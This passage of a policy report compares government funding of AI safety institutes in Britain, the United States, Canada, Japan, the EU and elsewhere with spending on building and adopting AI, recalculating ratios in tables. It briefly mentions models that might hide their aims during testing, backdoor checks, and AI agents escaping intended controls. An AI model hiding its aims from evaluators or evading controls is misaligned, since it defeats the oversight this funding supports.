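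Besides grants, the pledge includes datasets and research facilities, which the White House says agencies will contribute. Science Societies lists the Environmental Protection Agency as a contributor, although the agency had only $5 million for computing research in 2025 and the president requested none for 2026. Its contribution to the mission includes records of chemicals in the environment. If agencies count the value of data they already hold towards the $5 billion, that part involves no new spending.

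The defence department's $1.3 billion could be new money, but it is for 2027, and Congress had not settled that year's budget by early December 2026. It is 50% more than the $855 million the department had for all its AI research in 2025. Either military AI research is about to grow very quickly or the department is using a broader definition of AI research. The second seems at least partly true, because the department's research chief described its contribution as investment in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

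A year earlier, in July 2025, Congress passed a tax and spending law that gave the energy department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million to use AI in national security work. This $265 million in new money is already law, unlike most of the later pledge.

The $5 billion has no stated period, so its annual value is unknown. It would be about $1.7 billion a year over three years, or $1 billion a year over five. Neither figure should be added to the federal research total, because that total would normally already include a Genesis grant from NIH or NSF.

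#### What the Genesis Mission is for

The mission is mostly adoption spending. Its projects would use AI to look for the causes of chronic disease, predict when bridges and roads need repair, and search old telescope data for discoveries. But it also includes capability spending, on a project aimed at designing more efficient chips, including for AI, and on a shared computing platform that the energy department is building for the whole programme.

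A few projects are protective. Six agencies, including NIST, will use AI to detect unusual diseases early and trace their origins, which could help against an engineered pandemic. Other projects would speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapon parts.

### Supercomputers and the defence budget

In *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, Buntz (2026) reported that the president asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers for 2027. This is the largest single item of American capability spending, though it is still only a request. According to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, the money would pay for seven machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge, two of the energy department's national laboratories. The $1.2 billion is more than twice what the department had for AI research in 2025, excluding its nuclear weapons agency. The same request would cut the department's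 Office of Science by 13%.

If Congress agreed and other AI research spending stayed at its 2025 level, the American total would rise to about $5.4 billion. This assumes that the $1.2 billion pays for machines the government would not otherwise have bought. Some of the money may replace older supercomputers that were already due to retire.

NSF is also building a national computing centre, led by the University of Texas at Austin, and the 2027 request includes $81.5 million for it. The centre will serve researchers across all of science, so only part of the cost is AI spending.

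AI spending is most likely to grow in defence. The president asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, 42% more than the year before. The $1.3 billion for the Genesis Mission is less than a thousandth of that. The research figures in the council's report also understate what the armed forces spend on AI. In 2025 the defence department had $287 million for robots and autonomous systems outside DARPA, but counted only $3 million of it as AI research. A drone that navigates itself uses AI, but the department may have classified such projects by vehicle and not counted the software.

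### Research that makes AI both safer and more capable

Some research fits neither side of the comparison. American agencies count work on "AI security and resilience" as AI research, along with benchmarks and ways of evaluating models. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of UKRI's six priorities. This work could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it is counted in the same public totals as research meant to make AI more powerful.

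The same project can also make AI safer while promoting its development or adoption. A model that makes fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations is safer in a hospital, so more hospitals will buy it. Researchers developed a way to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make models do what people want. It worked well enough to help turn those models into popular products, which brought in money to build stronger ones.

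One way to sort such research is by whether companies would fund it without public money. Companies have good reason to pay for reliability that customers notice, but less reason to study whether a model would hide its aims during a test, because customers cannot see the benefit. By that standard, public money for the second kind of work is more clearly safety spending, even if companies later profit from the results. Neither government publishes enough detail for anyone to apply this standard to its budget.

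Uncertainty about how much AI research counts as safety work affects the safety total far more than the total for capability and adoption. Reclassifying a tenth of American AI research as safety work would reduce capability and adoption spending by only a tenth, but it would add $420 million to safety spending, about forty times CAISI's budget. There is no evidence that the true share is a tenth, and most work on reliable AI has little to do with catastrophic harm.

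### Annualised figures for both countries

The best single figures are £525 million to £840 million a year for Britain and $4.2 billion for the United States. The American figure covers only research, while the British one also includes supercomputers and company stakes. Several of the rows below overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

| Programme | Kind | Period | Status | Per year |
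|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | | | | |
| Action Plan without AISI | Mostly capability | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Budgeted | £440 million |
| UKRI's AI funding | Both | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Budgeted | £400 million |
| Action Plan and UKRI, allowing for overlap | Both | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Budgeted | £525 million to £840 million |
| Digital projects across government | Adoption, but only partly AI | 2026-27 to 2028-29 | Budgeted | £633 million, AI share unknown |
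| AI Frontiers | Adoption | 2025-26 | Budgeted | £40.5 million |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Federal AI research | About 60% capability, 40% adoption | 2025 | Appropriated | $4.2 billion |
| Federal AI research | Both | 2026 | Requested; Congress probably gave more | $2.8 billion |
| Genesis Mission ($5 billion) | Mostly adoption | Not stated | Announced, largely relabelled | Unknown |
| Data and nuclear security work under the 2025 law ($265 million) | Mostly adoption | Not stated | Appropriated | Unknown |
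| Seven AI supercomputers | Capability | 2027 | Requested | $1.2 billion |
| National computing centre in Texas | Capability, but only partly AI | 2027 | Requested | $81.5 million |

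## What do other governments spend on each side?

Canada gives its AI safety institute C$10 million a year, and in the same package it promised roughly C$460 million a year for building and adopting AI. Japan's institute received a one-off ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the winter of 2025-26, while the Japanese government's AI budget for 2026 is about ¥500 billion ($3.2 billion). Outside Britain and the United States, these two countries have the best-documented figures for both kinds of spending. In several other countries the institute is part of a university, a research laboratory or a larger public office, so its costs are hard to separate from its host's.

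### Canada

On 7 April 2024 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced C$2.4 billion (about US$1.7 billion) for AI from the coming federal budget. The package included C$50 million (about US$37 million) for a new AI safety institute, according to DataGuidance's *Canada* (2024). Most of the rest was for computing power, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*. *Federal Budget 2024*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, lists the smaller items that make up the remainder.

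| Part of the package | C$ million | Period | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI companies and researchers | 2,000 | Five years (assumed) | Capability |
| Help for start-ups, and AI in farming, healthcare and manufacturing | 200 | Five years | Mostly adoption |
| Help for smaller companies to build and use AI | 100 | Five years | Both |
| Support for workers affected by AI | 50 | Four years | Neither |
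| AI safety institute | 50 | Five years | Safety |
| **Total** | **2,400** | | |

The institute's share was about 2%. The first three rows add up to C$2.3 billion, or C$460 million a year if the computing money, like most of the other items, covers five years. The government promised as much for workers who might lose their jobs to AI as it did for the institute, and over a shorter period.

This money came on top of the more than C$2 billion that the government said it had committed to the AI industry and digital infrastructure since 2016 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024).

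In autumn 2024 the government promised more money to help turn AI research into products, according to a Government of Canada *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in parliament. The government's Global Innovation Clusters, which bring companies and researchers together, were to get C$150 million over three years, and three national AI research centres were to get C$24 million over two. Spread evenly, the two sums come to C$62 million for 2025-26, about six times what the safety institute gets in a year.

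The November 2025 budget included C$925.6 million for "sovereign public AI infrastructure", according to the National Post's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Spread over five years, that would be about C$185 million a year. Some of it may be computing money already announced in the 2024 package, so adding the two could count the same money twice. *Federal budget 2025*, an article republished from The Conversation, argues that the government's plan plays down regulation because the funding is "geared chiefly toward adoption". This report counts the infrastructure money as capability spending, but that does little to weaken the criticism.

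#### What the Canadian institute does with C$10 million

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre, so a search for the American centre's budget may turn up the Canadian one.

The Government of Canada's press release *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) calls the C$50 million an "initial budget". It quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying at the launch that the rapid development of frontier models made "substantial investment in AI safety research essential". About a year later, a ministry briefing, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), still gave the same amount, and the later budget items above show no increase.

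An office in the ministry handles policy and international work, while two other organisations run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government wants. CIFAR announced ten projects in June 2025, and the council had started 13 by the end of that year.

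Many of these projects concern harms that already exist, including deepfakes, fake evidence in court cases, and AI models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects. Others are closer to the Bletchley warning, such as a study of the risks of autonomous AI agents. In July 2025 the institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with AISI to fund alignment research, equal to a tenth of its annual budget. Canada therefore spends less than C$10 million a year on catastrophic risk through its institute, but the way ISED divides the budget doesn't show how much less.

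### Japan

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. It is based at IPA, a public technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and 12 ministries and agencies take part, along with five research and technology bodies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). It had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers (Japan AI Safety Institute, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, 2026). Some work mainly for IPA or for RIKEN, a national research institute, so the institute's budget may not have to cover their full salaries.

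The budget of Japan's AI Safety Institute grew from ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) for the financial year 2024 to ¥8.8 billion for 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's proposal for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). This 23-fold rise is the largest proportional increase for any institute with known figures, and the 2025 budget is about five times CAISI's yearly budget.

Both sums came from supplementary budgets, which Japan passes partway through the financial year, so neither is a regular annual grant. The financial year ends in March, and the Cabinet Office transferred the ¥8.8 billion to METI only on 30 January 2026, according to *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, its paper on its response to proposals from the ruling party. METI then passed the money to IPA. METI's plan for work under the supplementary budget, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), runs to March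 2027, so a budget labelled 2025 is mostly paying for work in 2026.

The ¥8.8 billion comes to ¥284 million ($1.8 million) for each of the 31 people, more than they could easily spend themselves. METI plans for companies to do much of the work under contract, such as building test datasets and tools for checking AI agents. The Cabinet Office also lists a dedicated test facility with its own computers, research on robots that work beside people, and preparations for testing frontier models before release.

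#### Why the government increased it

The Japanese Cabinet Office's proposal says that the country's AI safety institute lacked the staff and money to evaluate AI models itself, so it produced only guides for companies. It had not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions.

In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered an expansion of the country's AI safety institute to 200 people, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower, with 60 staff in financial year 2026 and 100 by 2028. Hiring is difficult even at that pace. The institute reports a general shortage of AI specialists, made worse by limits on civil service pay. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to allow higher salaries and to replace the institute's one-off funding with a stable yearly grant.

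The Cabinet Office proposed that the institute help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. As with CAISI, some of the money counted as safety spending is also meant to promote AI development and use.

#### Japan's spending on building and using AI

For 2026, Japan budgeted ¥455.9 billion for building AI and ¥43.8 billion for using it, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of that year's AI budget, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. The total AI budget rose from ¥196.9 billion to ¥502.7 billion in one year.

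One programme accounts for ¥387.3 billion, or 77% of the 2026 total. It will develop foundation models (large general models that other products build on) for robots and other machines. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports that METI will provide roughly ¥390 billion in 2026 for a new AI developer backed by a group including SoftBank, which is very probably the same money. *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the full plan, under which support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years. That would average ¥200 billion a year, about half of what METI is paying in the first year.

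Safety money follows the opposite pattern. Nearly all of it is in the supplementary budget:

| Budget | Building and using AI (¥ billion) | Making AI safe or trustworthy (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, initial | 178.0 | 0.6 |
| 2025, supplementary | At least 360.5 | 24.0, including 8.8 for the institute |
| 2026, initial | 499.7 | 1.1 |

The first row comes from the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, and the second from a list the office drew up in December 2025. Japan's initial budgets show almost no spending on AI safety and leave out the largest payment its institute has ever received.

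The ordinary budget for 2026 might have included a little more. The earlier *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists a Cabinet Office request for ¥680 million to work with the institute on the security of AI agents. Most of that request cannot be in the final ¥1.1 billion for trustworthy AI, because about ¥900 million of that money is for two other projects. The supplementary budget probably covered the work instead.

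Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, so the institute will need funding in the initial budget. The Cabinet Office's request for 2027, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), includes a new ¥100.9 billion item for AI designed for particular industries. The item also covers evaluating the safety and risks of powerful AI, but has no separate amount for that work. If the institute is funded from this item, Japan's safety spending will be harder to separate from adoption spending than it is now.

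Japan's economy ministry (METI) plans to request ¥7.7 trillion for fiscal 2027, about two and a half times as much as before, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). Of this, ¥4.5 trillion is for investment in areas including AI and chips. Part of the increase comes from moving costs out of supplementary budgets, so actual spending would grow by less.

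Japan also spends on protection outside its institute. In November 2026 it announced a package against AI-assisted cyberattacks worth $63 million, slightly more than the institute's ¥8.8 billion. The package includes a team that will use AI to look for weaknesses in computer systems (Ofonagoro, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026). The government also plans to add penalties to its AI law (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026).

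### The European Union

The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's AI Office. In 2026, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a Polish member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The member's question followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model and was partly about whether the EU had the technical skill to enforce its own rules.

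The Office was slow to reach that size. In May 2024 it was expected to have more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A later European Commission count was still "more than 125". Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office has well over 100 legal responsibilities and that it had attracted some strong researchers to its safety unit.

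The AI Office's budget would not be directly comparable with AISI's even if it were broken down in full. The Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so some of its money pays for investigations and legal work. Since August 2026 it has been able to require companies to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models, which AISI can get only by agreement. The Office also promotes AI, and the costs of its "Excellence in AI and Robotics" unit belong on the other side of this comparison.

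Assuming each person costs €150,000 a year, the safety unit's staff cost about €6 million a year and the whole Office's about €21 million. These rough estimates leave out computing and outside contracts.

Headcounts from third parties are less reliable. Japan's institute listed about 60 staff for the AI Office, less than half the Commission's figure, and about 60 for CAISI. A week later, Japan's Cabinet Office listed about 30 for CAISI, using information from 2024.

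The Office's enforcement work is likely to grow faster than its safety work. A proposal described by the Council of the EU would give the Office oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or used by very large online platforms. In November 2025 the Office was planning to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a "sandbox" where companies can try out AI under supervision (MLex, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). These hires could increase the Office's staff by more than a third without adding anyone who tests for catastrophic risks.

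To promote AI, the EU funds research grants and shared computing projects, some of them jointly with member states. An EU total would therefore include some spending that France, Germany and others also count in their own budgets.

### South Korea and Australia

South Korea has one of the largest AI budgets relative to the size of its economy. The government set aside 9.9 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount, as it tries to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, according to Digital Today (2026). The science ministry gets 5.1 trillion won, the industry ministry 1.7 trillion and the ministry for small companies and start-ups 900 billion.

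The total is about twice Japan's, although Japan's economy is more than twice as large. Part of the difference may come from how programmes are counted. Japan excludes programmes whose AI share is hard to work out, while a government that wants to show ambition can count the whole cost of a programme in which AI plays a small part.

South Korea's safety institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory. The laboratory can provide buildings, administration and some researchers, so the institute's own budget line would be lower than the full cost of running it.

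Australia has a newer institute, which the government announced in November 2025 and placed in the industry department. The opinion article *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE, May 2026) called for up to A$100 million a year (somewhat under US$75 million), describing this as "a rounding error against a $735 billion budget". That would be about 0.014% of the budget. Almost any specialist agency's funding looks tiny next to a national budget that includes pensions and hospitals, so the comparison doesn't help much in judging whether A$100 million is the right amount. The figure is an advocate's request, though it is easy to misquote as the institute's funding.

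### Institutes made out of existing bodies

The Japanese Cabinet Office sorts the main institutes by how they work. Britain and the United States build testing skills inside government. The Cabinet Office groups France with the EU, which relies on legal rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source tools and researchers outside government. Budget comparisons work best for the British and American approach, because a government that hires its own testers has to pay them from an identifiable budget.

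France created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 to coordinate existing organisations, such as the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Singapore made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute in 2024. It has since led, with Britain, tests of AI models in many languages, and it runs an international contest in which teams try to make AI systems misbehave. Either country could put more researchers on this work by changing the priorities of an existing organisation, without its institute appearing to cost more.

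India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that divides research among universities and other partners, so the partners' spending is as relevant as the hub's.

China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, research laboratories and policy institutes that appeared at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Some of its members also build AI models, which makes their safety spending particularly hard to separate from capability spending. China's main diplomatic effort has gone into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai, and into access to AI for poorer countries.

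Listing a budget of zero for such institutes would be as misleading as the zero in DSIT's accounts for AISI before 2025. Counting their hosts' full budgets would also be wrong, because Inria and Nanyang Technological University spend most of their money on things unrelated to AI safety.

### Does the international network have money of its own?

The institutes also work together through a network, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy were among those governments, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but they were not separate members when the network first met in San Francisco that November. It then had ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Australia joined a year before it announced its institute, so membership is not evidence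 that a country was funding one.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At its fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name describes the network's work fairly well. By July 2025 members had published the results of two joint exercises to test AI models across languages and improve test methods, and in February 2026 they published a paper on where they agreed and disagreed about evaluating AI.

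ISED and Japan's institute both describe the network in some detail, but neither mentions a common budget. Each member appears to pay for its own share of the work. Canada hosted the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver and tested models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, while Britain now coordinates the network. Funding the work separately keeps costs low, but the network can do little that its members' own budgets don't already cover. If CAISI or Canada's institute lost half of its staff, the network would have no fund to replace their work.

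Money sometimes crosses borders in other ways. Canada's C$1 million partnership with AISI, for example, should count as Canadian spending, not British.

### The pairs side by side

The dollar figures use rates of C$1 = US$0.74 and ¥158 = US$1, which match the conversions by DataGuidance and Çelebi. The rates for the euro and the won are approximate. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Government | Institute's start and host | Staff | Institute money | Building and adopting AI | How firm are the figures? |
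|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024, ISED | – | C$10 million a year ($7 million) | C$460 million a year ($340 million) | Institute: official, averaged over five years. Other side: weak, because it assumes a period for the computing money and omits later budgets |
| Japan | February 2024, IPA | 31, including shared posts | ¥8.8 billion, one-off ($56 million) | ¥499.7 billion in 2026 ($3.2 billion) | Both official, but from different budget years |
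| European Union | June 2024, European Commission | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | About €6 million a year for safety staff ($7 million) | – | Weak: assumes €150,000 a person and leaves out computing |
| South Korea | November 2024, government research laboratory | – | – | 9.9 trillion won in 2026 ($7 billion) | Official total, but possibly a broad count |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, industry department | – | – | – | The A$100 million a year is only a proposal |
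| France | January 2025, several public bodies | – | – | – | Costs spread over member bodies |
| Singapore | 2024, Nanyang Technological University | – | – | – | Costs partly those of an existing centre |
| India | Announced January 2025, hub with outside partners | – | – | – | Costs spread over partners |
| China | February 2025, network of existing institutions | – | – | – | Some members also build AI models |

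## How large is the gap, and how far does it depend on the measure?

AISI's planned budget for 2026-27 is 7% to 11% of what Britain plans to spend each year on building and adopting AI. For CAISI the figure is about 0.4%. Other reasonable ways of counting can raise or lower either percentage several-fold, but CAISI's is well below AISI's on every measure that counts the same things in both countries.

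### Why AISI's share is both 12% and 0.5%

AISI's £240 million is 12% of the £2 billion that the 2025 Spending Review provided for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, as Civil Service World reported:

240 ÷ 2,000 = 12%

AISI's budget for 2025-26 was also about 0.5% of what its department planned to spend on research and development that year, according to DSIT:

69.0 ÷ 13,587.1 = 0.51%

A supporter of the government could quote the 12% figure, and a critic could quote 0.5%. The 0.5% is AISI's share of £13.6 billion, most of which pays for things that have little to do with AI, such as satellites, medical research and university laboratories. That total includes a £95 million payment, delayed from the previous year, for a Met Office supercomputer, which was more than AISI's whole budget. The 0.5% therefore shows how AISI's budget compares with spending on British science, but it is not much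 use for judging how the government divides its AI money.

The 12% is closer to the point, but it compares AISI with a total that includes AISI. Leaving AISI out of the £2 billion gives 240 ÷ 1,760, or 13.6%. The Action Plan also omits much of UKRI's AI funding. Including that funding gives the £525 million to £840 million a year that Britain plans to spend on building and adopting AI, and a spending ratio of:

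60 ÷ 840 = 7.1%, or 60 ÷ 525 = 11.4%

With the October 2026 package, AISI would have £360 million over the four years to March 2030, if all the new money arrives by then. The package also adds £413 million of capability and adoption spending. That includes £230 million for the biosecurity laboratory and two cyber-defence projects, which are meant to protect people but do so by using AI. With these additions, the ratio is between 9.5% and 14.3%.

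The October package alone gives a more favourable picture, with two pounds spent on protection for every pound spent on anything else. But one package may not be typical, and the £2 billion plan from the year before had very different proportions.

### CAISI, Canada and Japan

CAISI had about $15 million in 2025, including half of its two-year loan, and federal agencies had $4,191.3 million for AI research:

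15 ÷ 4,191.3 = 0.36%

Without the loan, the ratio is 0.24%. The American total covers only research, while the British one includes supercomputers and stakes in companies, so an American ratio calculated on the same basis would be lower. Adding all of DARPA's electronics research and all federal advanced computing would raise the American total to about $6.6 billion and lower the ratio to 0.23%, though this would overstate AI spending.

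For 2027, the president has requested increases for both CAISI, to $27 million, and AI supercomputers, to $1.2 billion. If Congress approved both and funding for other AI research stayed at its 2025 level, the ratio would rise to only 0.50%.

| Government | Institute budget ÷ capability and adoption spending | Spending ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, before the October 2026 package | £60 million ÷ £525 million to £840 million | 7.1% to 11.4% |
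| Canada | C$10 million ÷ C$460 million | 2.2% |
| Japan, 2025 budgets | ¥8.8 billion ÷ ¥538.5 billion | 1.6% |
| United States, 2025 | $15 million ÷ $4,191.3 million | 0.36% |

Canada's ratio is probably too high, because the C$460 million a year it is based on leaves out later promises. Japan's ratio depends on including the supplementary budget, which paid for nearly all of the country's safety work. In the initial 2026 budget, everything Japan lists as making AI safe or trustworthy comes to 0.2% of what it will spend on building and using AI.

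### Shares of public spending and national income

British public spending was £1,365.6 billion in 2025-26, according to Financial News' *Public spending rises 5.8% to £1,365.6bn as debt interest falls* (2026). The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expects £1,449 billion in 2026-27, or 45.6% of national income, which implies a national income of about £3,178 billion.

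The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and American national income is a little over $30 trillion. These round figures are precise enough here, because an error of 5% in either would barely change the results. The institutes' shares are so small that they are easier to read as pounds or dollars per million:

| Institute budget | Per million of public spending | Per million of national income |
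|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025-26 (£69.0 million) | £51 | – |
| AISI, 2026-27 (£60 million) | £41 | £19 |
| AISI, average with the October money (£90 million) | £62 | £28 |
| CAISI, 2026 ($15 million) | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| CAISI, 2027 request ($27 million) | $3.90 | $0.90 |

Under the 2026-27 plan, AISI's share of British public spending is about 19 times CAISI's share of US federal spending, and its share of national income is about 38 times CAISI's. The multiples differ mainly because the British spending total includes local councils, while the American one leaves out states and cities. American governments at all levels spend roughly $11 trillion a year, and with that total, AISI's share of public spending is about 30 times CAISI's.

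These shares are all flawed as measures of testing, because examining a particular model costs about the same for a large government as for a small one, so a small country has to spend a larger share of its budget to do the same work. A currency conversion better shows how much testing each institute can afford. Hürriyet Daily News converted AISI's extra £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, a little over five times what CAISI had in 2026.

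### Would matching Britain cost the United States $850 million?

In its case for a larger CAISI, IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it matched Britain's spending on AISI "as a fraction of total government budget". IFP's main text doesn't include the figures behind this result.

With the 2025-26 figures, the result is less than half as large:

69.0 ÷ 1,365,600 = 0.00505%

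0.00505% × $7,000,000 million = $354 million

Raising federal spending slightly, to $8 trillion a year, would not close the gap, because the result would be $404 million. For the result to reach $850 million, federal spending would have to be nearly $17 trillion a year, or AISI's budget would have to be about £166 million.

Using departmental expenditure limits as the British total instead gives a much closer result. These limits are the part of public spending that the Treasury fixes in advance for each department, and they exclude most pensions, benefits and debt interest. The Chartered Institute of Housing's *Table 12a Total Managed Expenditure (TME)* lists them as £632.3 billion for 2025-26 and £666.4 billion for 2026-27, which is less than half of all public spending.

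| AISI's yearly budget | British total | AISI's share | Same share of $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million | £1,449 billion, all public spending | 0.0041% | $290 million |
| £69.0 million | £1,365.6 billion, all public spending | 0.0051% | $354 million |
| £90 million | £1,449 billion, all public spending | 0.0062% | $435 million |
| £69.0 million | £632.3 billion, departmental limits | 0.0109% | $764 million |
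| £80 million | £666.4 billion, departmental limits | 0.0120% | $840 million |

The last row nearly reproduces IFP's figure. It spreads AISI's £240 million over three years, although DSIT's plans spread it over four, and then divides by departmental limits. The match could be a coincidence, but if IFP did something like this, its comparison was inconsistent, because the $7 trillion includes pensions and debt interest, which the departmental limits exclude.

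The nearest American equivalent of departmental limits is discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year at roughly $1.8 trillion. AISI's 0.0109% share of the British limits would be just under $200 million of that. The two categories don't match exactly, since the British limits include the National Health Service, while discretionary spending excludes Medicare, the American health programme for older people. Using spending by all levels of American government gives about $560 million. The middle figure, $354 million, fits IFP's wording most naturally, and none of the consistent comparisons reaches $850 million.

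IFP wrote before the October package. If AISI received the whole £120 million in 2027-28, it would have £180 million that year, and the American equivalent would be about $870 million. IFP's figure would then be about right, but only for that year.

The correction weakens the number more than it weakens IFP's argument. Matching Britain's share would still take about 24 times CAISI's 2026 funding and 13 times the president's 2027 request.

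### What to add to the institutes' budgets

Britain had other AI security research before the October package. Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine that the government had put an initial £8.22 million into a Laboratory for AI Security Research. That is about an eighth of AISI's yearly budget. The laboratory's partners include AISI, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and the last two may keep most of their own spending on AI risks secret.

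Grants are also easy to miss. AISI's Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, according to DSIT. Only the contributions from UKRI and ARIA should be added to a British public total, and those amounts are unpublished.

In the United States, other departments hold most of the government's weapons expertise. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, and so to need fewer staff of its own. CAISI's budget would not include the time of those departments' specialists, even though a test of whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon would be of little use without them.

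Company contributions raise the total further. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the British biosecurity laboratory credits worth up to £200 million, more than three times AISI's budget for 2026-27. HM Treasury says Google DeepMind and the London company Basecamp Research are also partners, but it gives no value for their help. AISI also gets early access to unreleased models, which has no market price but is essential to some of its most important work.

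An estimate of what a government can do about AI risk should include these contributions, but they are poor evidence of how much the government cares. A minister gives up nothing when a company donates credits, and the company can withdraw them.

### What to take away from them

Some institute work serves trade, standards or ordinary law enforcement. DSIT said that AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund would increase public confidence in AI, "driving up adoption and boosting growth". HM Treasury presented the October security measures as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

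A commercial motive is not a good reason to exclude money from the comparison. If a researcher finds a way to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, the public is safer even if the minister who funded the work mainly wanted economic growth. The comparison should exclude money for activities that would do little to prevent a catastrophe, such as promoting a country's technical standards abroad or investigating AI-assisted fraud.

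Neither institute publishes a breakdown that separates spending on serious risks from other spending. IFP's costing of a fully funded CAISI offers a rough guide. It prices four areas of work at $52.0 million before support staff, computing and contracts. About 20% of that, $10.2 million, is for sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry. Some of this work would reduce serious risks, for example by adding AI incidents to the emergency plans that companies already follow, so excluding all of it probably understates spending on those risks.

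### Narrow and broad ratios

The narrow definition used here counts 80% of an institute's ordinary budget. The excluded 20% comes from IFP's costing and is only an assumption for AISI, whose standards and crime work could take up a larger or smaller share. For CAISI, the definition also excludes the loan, which was meant to help federal agencies adopt AI securely.

The broad definition counts the whole institute plus public programmes aimed at serious AI-related dangers. For Britain, those programmes are the October funding for biosecurity (£165 million), cybersecurity (£154 million) and the unit that responds to AI agents outside their intended controls (£40 million). For the United States, the only addition with a usable figure is the rest of NIST's AI work, which brings the 2025 total to $51.0 million.

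The British calculation covers the four years to March 2030. It assumes that UKRI's AI funding overlaps with the Action Plan only in the three projects that UKRI named, which gives £2,937 million for building and adopting AI before the October package. The package adds £413 million under the narrow definition but only £183 million under the broad one, which counts the £230 million for projects that use AI to protect people as safety funding.

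| | Safety spending | Capability and adoption spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, narrow | 360 × 0.8 = £288 million | 2,937 + 413 = £3,350 million | 8.6% |
| Britain, broad | 360 + 165 + 40 + 154 = £719 million | 2,937 + 183 = £3,120 million | 23% |
| Britain, broad with company credits | 719 + 200 = £919 million | £3,120 million | 29% |
| United States, narrow | 10 × 0.8 = $8 million | $4,191 million | 0.19% |
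| United States, broad | $51 million | 4,191 − 51 = $4,140 million | 1.2% |

The British ratio nearly triples from the narrow measure to the broad one, and the American ratio is more than six times as large. The British range is wider still because the overlap between the British programmes is unknown. The narrow ratio could be as low as 7.6% and the broad one, without company credits, as high as 31%.

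The broad American figure is certainly too low, because it leaves out whatever the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Department of Energy spend on making AI secure or controllable. Federal reports count that spending as general AI research. The American figure would match Britain's 23% only if about $785 million of federal AI research, 19% of the total, were safety work. That is hard to believe, since 30% of the total goes to the National Institutes of Health for medicine.

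The table leaves out the billions of dollars a year that the US federal government spends on cyber defence and protection against biological attack. This spending might also stop an AI-assisted attack, and counting all of it would make the American ratio much larger, putting safety spending above American spending on AI research. But most of these programmes existed long before anyone worried about frontier AI, and the table also leaves out similar British ones. It is reasonable to count only programmes that a government created or expanded because of AI, although officials have an incentive to relabel old programmes so that they qualify.

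### Perhaps testing is just cheap

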